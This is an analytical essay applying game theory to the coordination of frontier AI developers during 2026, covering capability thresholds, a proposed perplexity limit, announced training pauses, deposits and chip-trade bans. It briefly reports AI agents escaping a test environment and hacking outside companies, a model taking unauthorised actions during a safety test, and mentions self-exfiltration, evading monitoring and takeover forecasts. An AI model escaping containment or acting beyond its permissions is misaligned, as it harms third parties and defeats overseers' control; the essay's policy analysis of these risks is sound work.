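*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which disaster strikes when the technology crosses a threshold that nobody can see, though both firms know how likely each further step is to cross it. The firms cannot pace, so they have to decide when to stop. If each sees at once when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it expected its rival to stand still. In one example, where the firms compete for shares of a growing market, a monopolist would stop at a technology level of 1.9, while two competing firms can go as far as 3.5.

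The firms in *Racing to Ruin* stop in time without knowing where the threshold is, whereas the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game failed under threshold uncertainty. Players in that game chose once and simultaneously, so none could hold back first and see whether the others followed. But the firms in *Racing to Ruin* agree on the risk of every further step, an advantage that AI developers lack.

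## Whether a threshold for AI can be located

A natural threshold, such as a cliff edge, is the point where catastrophe becomes possible. An agreed line, such as a speed limit, is a limit that the parties choose and must enforce themselves. Drivers keep away from a cliff without any police, but many ignore a speed limit that nobody enforces.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game, the experimenters imposed the loss, as nature would. If a group needed 150 chips and bought 149, every player lost €15, and nobody had to catch or punish anyone. The players also set targets and made pledges, but most broke their pledges when the range of possible thresholds was wide and falling one chip short made little difference. The successful groups therefore show how people behave near a threshold they can locate, but provide little evidence about whether they would respect a limit they had set themselves.

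A penalty could substitute for a natural threshold. If inspectors took €15 from each player whenever a group missed its target, the players would have the same incentives as with a known threshold, provided the inspectors could count accurately. Suppose instead that the inspectors' errors meant the penalty might begin anywhere in a range 20 chips wide. Contributing one more chip would then reduce a player's chance of paying the penalty by a twentieth. That reduction is worth €0.75, which is less than the chip's net cost of €0.95. An agreed limit therefore fails if nobody can measure it precisely, for the same reason that a natural threshold fails when its location is unknown.

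### Abrupt or gradual danger

The most likely natural threshold in AI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not reached this point and may never reach it, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. People can slow the research by stopping work as long as they do part of it, but once AI does all of it, each system could build a more capable one faster than people could check the results.

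*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Others see gradual change where Anthropic sees a threshold. Linch argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) that self-improvement is already in its early-to-middle stages, because current AI speeds up the training of future models. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and no single step in that rise clearly separates safe AI from dangerous AI. Mengesha adds that many harms from AI lack clear boundaries. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail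 to improve itself, or long use of a model might gradually harm vulnerable people.

Danger may also accumulate over time. If running systems at today's level of capability carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, the risk would be 11% over a year and 45% over five years. Developers could not then make themselves safe by keeping capability at that level.

A gradual process can still be quick. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz reports widely differing forecasts in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). The safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

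A gradual danger can give developers the same incentives as a hidden threshold. If each chip between 100 and 200 made catastrophe one percentage point less likely, it would be worth €0.15 to its buyer, the same as if a sharp threshold lay somewhere in that range. A self-interested player would therefore keep the euro instead of buying a chip. Researchers can narrow down the position of a hidden threshold, but they cannot create one where the danger is gradual. Even perfect knowledge of a gradual danger would leave developers in a prisoner's dilemma.

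### Capability thresholds in safety policies

Developers have set their own thresholds in their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these thresholds specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can test for this by asking novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

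Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such capability thresholds, and according to Mengesha, their policies firmly commit them to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But a capability threshold only marks where a company thinks it needs more protection. It is not a natural threshold, because catastrophe need not become possible at that point. It is not an agreed line either, because each company chooses its own, can revise it and enforces it itself.

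A company's obligations on reaching a threshold also vary. In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep certain protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. For the threshold at which AI automates enough of its research, it instead commits to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

A threshold's wording can also create uncertainty. That version placed the research threshold where AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Linch explains that AI assistance speeds up research work but does not directly supply more chips or data, so researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive to double overall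 progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Under the current policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, as Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

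METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table compares METR's estimates with the threshold of 2. Most of the estimates are from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

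| Evidence | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it.

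On 9 November, Anthropic said in the technical documentation for its newest model that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on effects it had already seen in existing ones. The statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

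Anthropic had good reason to count the acceleration it expected from future models. Benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is done, and Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had failed to notice a past acceleration until it was over. A developer that waited for proof could pass a natural threshold before knowing it was there. But rivals cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

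Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Facts that would help locate a danger threshold would often also help a rival catch up, so competition keeps developers more uncertain about where the threshold is. Full disclosure would not remove the uncertainty, however. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

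Measurements of single models can be even less precise. Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The 95% interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Players in the chip game did not always know where the threshold was, but they could count their chips, whereas developers are unsure both where the danger begins and how close they are to it.

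### A limit set by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers jointly set limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

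They suggest perplexity as the yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

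OpenAI measures perplexity on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. This suggests that perplexity tracks something important, but solving mathematical problems is not in itself dangerous, and Pachocki did not identify a perplexity at which catastrophe becomes possible.

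A limit on perplexity would therefore be an agreed line. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They said the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. If losing that ability is what makes catastrophe possible, such a limit might end up close to a natural threshold.

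### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards them for good outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his figures:

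| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the most advanced of the four models by loss, but it ranks third on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

Kaplan also warned that developers can change their loss by altering how they train a model or how they format the test. A company close to the limit could therefore stay within it without making its model less capable. If the limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

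In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap that held perplexity fixed. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year's progress would take about two years under the cap. Models could still reach a natural threshold, but later.

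Developers cannot yet compare their losses either, because each tests on its own code. A loss of 0.7 may mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic, so only the trends are comparable. A common test would solve this, but any text that all developers held could end up in their training data and artificially lower the losses.

Kaplan would combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggested that outside evaluators work inside the companies. A developer would find it harder to manipulate several measures than one, and the ability to evade monitoring is more directly related to the danger than perplexity is. But METR could not determine AI's effect on research in eleven weeks. The parties would also have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results, as loss and the index do for GPT-4.5.

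### Which side of the dividing line?

Full cooperation stops being an equilibrium beyond a dividing line that depends on the loss from a catastrophe (X) and on the cost (cB) and direct benefit (b) of the last unit of restraint. No one has measured these quantities for AI, or expressed the uncertainty about the danger in units of restraint, so no one can calculate which side of the line frontier developers are on.

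The rule can still show what they would have to believe. Suppose that developers need to delay for somewhere between zero and 24 months to avoid a catastrophe, with every length equally likely. If all the others wait for the full 24 months, a developer that waits through the last month lowers the risk by 1/24. Waiting is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would cost it at least 24 times what it would gain by going a month early, including the value of the lead. If it doubts that there is any danger to avoid, the loss must be larger still:

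| Chance that the danger is real | Loss needed, in months of gains |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24 |
| 10% | 240 (20 years) |
| 1% | 2,400 (200 years) |

A developer that was certain of the danger and feared extinction would easily pass this test. One that put the chance at 1% and counted only its own future profits would probably fail, since few companies stand to lose two centuries' worth of gains. If the most advanced system determines whether the threshold is crossed, one such developer at the frontier is enough to undo the others' restraint. The evidence therefore weakly suggests that full cooperation among frontier developers would not sustain itself.

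In this example, narrowing the range from 24 months to six would cut the loss needed to a quarter. Convincing the sceptic who gives the danger a 1% chance that it is real would cut the loss needed to a hundredth, so persuasion might achieve more than locating the threshold precisely.

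## What developers and governments say and do

Each model predicts a different relation between what competitors promise and what they do. In an arms race, a developer gains by calling for restraint, because others might listen, and if they do, it gains further by racing. It would drop its own offers once keeping them put it at a disadvantage. In an assurance game, a developer would refuse to hold back alone but would keep its word once it could see its rivals holding back. If the danger begins at an unknown point, developers would behave like the players in the chip game whose threshold lay between 100 and 200, who set high targets, pledged slightly less than those targets and gave about half of what they had pledged.

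| | Arms race | Assurance game | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a joint slowdown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holds back alone | No | Only if it expects others to follow | Only where this is cheap |
| After a rival verifiably slows | Races | Slows too | Slows less than it pledged |
| On learning where the danger begins | Races | Still waits for its rivals | Keeps its pledges |

### A promise dropped and a promise offered

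Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

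Uncertainty about thresholds was also a factor. Anthropic said that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic took precautions itself, but its doubts weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

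Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

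A promise that lapses under competitive pressure is consistent with an assurance game as well as an arms race. Anthropic's old promise to stop did not depend on what its rivals did, and in both games a developer does better to race against a rival that races (P > S). The change therefore shows that Anthropic expected its rivals to carry on, but not what it would do if they stopped.

In June, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Under its conditions, well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

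A player in an assurance game would make this offer. Yet Anthropic also wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a developer that continued while others paused could take the lead. That describes an arms race, in which T is greater than R. Anthropic may feel this temptation itself, or it may believe that only its rivals do, much as each superpower misjudged the other in Plous's account of the nuclear arms race.

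### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's current policy includes three commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All relevant competitors can argue strongly that their risk is contained | To delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions |
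| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is close to a written strategy for an assurance game. However, the promise binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor qualifies, so one careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were five competitors and each had an independent 90% chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only 59% of the time.

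The table leaves out a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay in that case, although the July version of its policy adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment applies. Its promise to delay while ahead resembles the leader's behaviour in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the size of the lead limits how much safety the leader can choose.

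Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, a term that the February policy ties to its threshold for automated research. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met that threshold, so these promises may soon be tested for the first time.

OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

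OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its rules when a rival is careless. This makes sense whenever P is greater than S, which is true in both an arms race and an assurance game. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is more informative, because a developer in an arms race would want to break it. If every developer had a clause like OpenAI's, a careless release by any one of them could give all the others grounds to relax their safeguards.

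### The summer of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

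OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. This required little of them, since the statement did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* supports the request but describes it as a call to prepare for future coordination. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

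In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Its new monitoring was using extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models needed to run.

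OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its policy required a pause once a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, and it thought that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI acted without waiting for its main rival, Anthropic, which had said four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

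In a strict arms race, no developer would slow down alone. But OpenAI had private reasons to pause, because its agents had just broken into other companies' systems. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The pause also lasted only two weeks, about a seventh of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier in December.

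The episode fits an uncertain threshold better. OpenAI slowed down only when evidence of danger became clearer, and then only partly. It announced on 7 August that it was delaying Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), then released it less than four weeks later. Meanwhile, it was rewriting the policy that contained the threshold. The company's reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), was that models were now reaching limits it had mostly drawn up in 2023. A sceptic could reply that those limits never bound OpenAI, since it was rewriting them as models reached them.

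Around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents, in one of which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. These incidents are enough to explain the pause, though it could also look like one developer slowing down because another had, as the assurance game predicts. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry instead credited the employees' statement.

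Anthropic also announced its pause only afterwards, so rivals could not respond to it at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He did not think that greatly accelerating this research was the right choice for the field as a whole.

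Pachocki's best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others. If he is right, a developer that holds back gives up some protection as well as profit, which lowers S and makes restraint harder.

On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Two days later it said that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports these announcements alongside the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

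In 2026, developers aimed for a verified worldwide slowdown, pledged to hold back under certain conditions, and paused some training for a few weeks. The chip game would suggest this decline from aims to pledges to actions, but an arms race with non-binding talk would produce much the same gap between words and actions. Beyond the dividing line, players in the chip game also face a prisoner's dilemma.

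### Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against a pause on 8 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". His argument assumes only that China will race and that the United States would do better racing too (P) than pausing alone (S). It leaves open whether the United States would pause if China did, so it fits both an assurance game and an arms race. But such a strong fear of losing lowers S, which would make restraint difficult even in an assurance game.

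The US government has acted less consistently. In the summer of 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of another. So the government will restrict its own companies over a security risk, but these measures limited who could use the models and did not stop the companies from training new ones.

Some American supporters of pacing also want to stay ahead. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the employees' statement but insisted that America must lead in AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, with tighter export controls on China. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but until then he wants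 the coalition to be able to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments.

Beijing could see this as an offer to stop the race while China is behind and short of chips. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state far enough behind races even when it is certain that the leader will pause. If China refused a pause on such terms, it might be responding sensibly to its position rather than misreading American intentions.

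One Chinese response to Anthropic's proposal suggests a misreading. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) states that the company had called on major laboratories around the world to slow down or pause, and notes that it had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. But Anthropic had asked for the option of a pause and offered to slow down if others did. A reader who missed that condition would think the company was asking its rivals to stop. This is only one university centre's account, though, and is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe.

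Bessent may be misreading China in turn, since he assumed it would refuse to slow down. Only a concrete offer of a joint, verified slowdown would show whether he is right.

### Who gains from a call for restraint?

Many critics think the companies' calls for restraint are self-serving. Quartz noted that investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion when it made its case for a joint pause. On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares were due to go on sale, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed too.

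Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but the charge about regulation is harder to judge. Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so they would cover Anthropic and its largest rivals. But a joint pause would favour whoever was ahead when it began, as it does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. A leader could therefore sincerely want a joint pause, keep to it, and benefit from it.

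The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. Anyone who doubts that claim will see little shared loss to avoid, and so little reason for developers to hold back except to slow down their competitors.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, argues that technology companies have long called for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite. As an example, he cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

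These critics may be right about motives, but that does not show which game the developers are playing. A developer would want its rivals to slow down in an arms race, so that it could win, and also in an assurance game, so that it could safely slow down too. As Aumann argued about promises, a listener can't learn which kind of developer is speaking from words that both kinds would use.

### What would count as evidence

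A gesture that requires a sacrifice is not necessarily more convincing than a promise, because a developer that plans to cheat may be willing to sacrifice more than one that doesn't. Suppose that two developers have the payoffs R = 3 and P = 2, but that T is 4 for one, which is in an arms race, and 2.5 for the other, which is in an assurance game. Each considers a gesture that would persuade its rival to hold back instead of racing. The developer in the arms race would then race and get 4 instead of 2, so it would give up as much as 2 to make the gesture. The developer in the assurance game would hold back and get 3 instead of 2, so it would give up no more than 1.

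A sacrifice is therefore good evidence only if it is greater for a developer that intends to race than for one that does not. Giving up a large training run meets this test, unlike spending on safety advertising, because the developer loses some of the capability it would need to win. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run is better evidence than its spending on monitoring, if outsiders can confirm that the run has not started.

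A developer's willingness to accept inspection can also help show whether it is in an assurance game or an arms race. In an assurance game, a developer loses little except trade secrets by letting others inspect it, and it might invite inspectors before its rivals do. In an arms race, inspection would take away its chance to cheat unseen, so it can be expected to agree only to a deal that also binds its rivals.

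The evidence on inspection is mixed so far. Both companies asked METR to review their summer incidents, and Anthropic later let METR assess the company's pace of progress, though with heavy redactions. Amodei wants outside testing to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block dangerous models. None of these arrangements would let one company confirm that another had stopped training.

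The most direct evidence is what a developer does after a rival slows down. Suppose an observer thinks an arms race and an assurance game equally likely. The table shows how one observation would change that estimate, using invented probabilities:

| What the developer does | Chance in an arms race | Chance in an assurance game | New probability of an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a joint pause | 90% | 90% | 50% |
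| Pauses after an accident of its own | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| Slows down after a rival verifiably does | 20% | 80% | 80% |

A second, independent response of the last kind would raise the probability to 94%. The 2026 pauses belong mostly in the middle row, because both companies stopped after their own models had misbehaved.

A better test would be for one developer to announce a pause in advance, without an accident having prompted it, and to set start and end dates and admit inspectors. Outsiders would record whether its rivals sped up, carried on or slowed down. If the rivals slowed down but did less than they had promised, the reason might be uncertainty about the threshold where the danger begins. They should then come closer to keeping their promises once evaluators had narrowed down where that threshold lies, whereas in an arms race this information would make little difference.

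Lawmakers have asked for something similar. On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Almost three months later, Altman and Brockman were still proposing that developers agree on limits.

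## What coordination each model makes achievable

In an arms race, a developer races even when certain that its rival will hold back, so better information and sincere promises don't change its decision. Threats can sustain restraint if the race lasts long enough, but they are less effective if the race will end decisively. Without effective threats, an agreement works only if it changes the payoffs, by lowering the payoff from racing or reducing the loss from defeat. Tan calculates how large such changes would have to be.

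### Deposits and shared prizes

Under Tan's liability scheme, a developer would put a large sum into escrow or a bond before deploying AGI. It would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. The scheme takes the money in advance because a fine due only after human extinction would deter nobody, since no one would be left to collect it.

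In the earlier example, AGI has an 85% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 0.1, and each of two developers loses 10 in a catastrophe. A developer deploys ahead of its rival once safe AGI is worth more than 0.12 to the winner. But deployment is worthwhile for the two developers together only if safe AGI is worth more than 3.65, because they would lose a total of 20 in a catastrophe. Tan shows that a deposit of 20, or 2D, would make a developer wait until safe AGI was worth 3.65. The deposit has to match both developers' losses because a developer's own loss cancels out of its decision.

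In Tan's formula, a developer loses the deposit only if its AI proves unsafe, which has a 15% chance here. Under the rule he describes in words, a developer that skipped certification would certainly lose it, so a deposit of 3 would have the same effect.

He also proposes a windfall clause, which would guarantee the loser a share of the winner's gains. The table shows combinations of share and deposit that would make developers wait until AGI was worth 3.65.

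| Loser's share of the prize | Deposit, if lost only when the AI is unsafe | Deposit, if lost for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 3 |
| 20% | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 48.4% | 0 | 0 |

Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of 2D if D is the cost of global ruin. He thinks deposits would work best for disasters that civilisation would survive, and that even a deposit that is too small delays deployment. The deposit of 3 is also large, at about four-fifths of what AGI would be worth at that point.

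A government could demand deposits from the companies it regulates, but nobody could demand one from a government. The windfall clause would also be hard to enforce, because a winner that dominates every rival, as Tan assumes it will, could refuse to pay. Rivals would have more reason to trust the clause if they received something before the race ended, such as shares in the leading company.

### A trade ban that draws outsiders in

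The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set falling limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. As Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains, the treaty also banned trade in these chemicals, and in products that used them, between members and non-members. Each new member shrank the market open to non-members, until the remaining countries had little choice but to join.

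Suppose there are ten countries, and each gains 1 from trading with each of the others. Phasing out the chemicals costs a country 5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| Other members | Joins, no ban | Stays out, no ban | Joins, with ban | Stays out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −4 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
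| 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

Without the ban, a country always does better by staying out, although all ten would be better off if they all joined. The ban makes joining better once seven others have joined, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game where either everybody joins or nobody does. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) likewise concludes that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game.

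The ozone treaty passed its tipping point. Only 46 countries ratified it at first, but they included all the major producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. By 2009 every country had ratified it.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a ban on selling advanced chips to developers outside an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. The governments that host these companies could cut off outsiders even if the agreement had few members.

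A trade ban encourages outsiders to join only if members lift it for those who do. Export controls that stayed in place whatever China did would give China no reason to slow down. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. In the example, a ban also hurts the eight members, because each gives up trade with two outsiders. Outsiders may therefore doubt that members will keep the ban in place for long.

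### Starting together

In an assurance game, each party is willing to hold back but afraid to do so alone. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett sees the same fear in climate negotiations, where a country may refuse to cut emissions without assurance that others will too.

A minimum-participation clause removes the danger of going first, because the agreement takes effect only when enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

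In the assurance game with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, each player must be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Now suppose the players can sign a pledge that binds neither until both have signed. A player that signs gets 4 if the other signs too. If the other refuses, both keep racing and get 2. A player that refuses gets 2 either way, so signing is never worse than refusing, however little the players trust each other. Once the pledge is in force, neither gains by breaking it, since racing alone brings only 3. In an arms race, players would also sign, but each would then want to cheat.

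Choosing the minimum number of signatories is difficult when one frontier developer can undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose six developers each have an independent 90% chance of signing. An agreement that requires all six has a 53% chance of taking effect. Requiring at least five raises that chance to 89% but may leave a leading developer free to race. Negotiators could instead name the developers whose signatures are essential and let the others join later.

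### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: monitoring known AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They compare eight sets of proposals and find that most attention goes to known chips.

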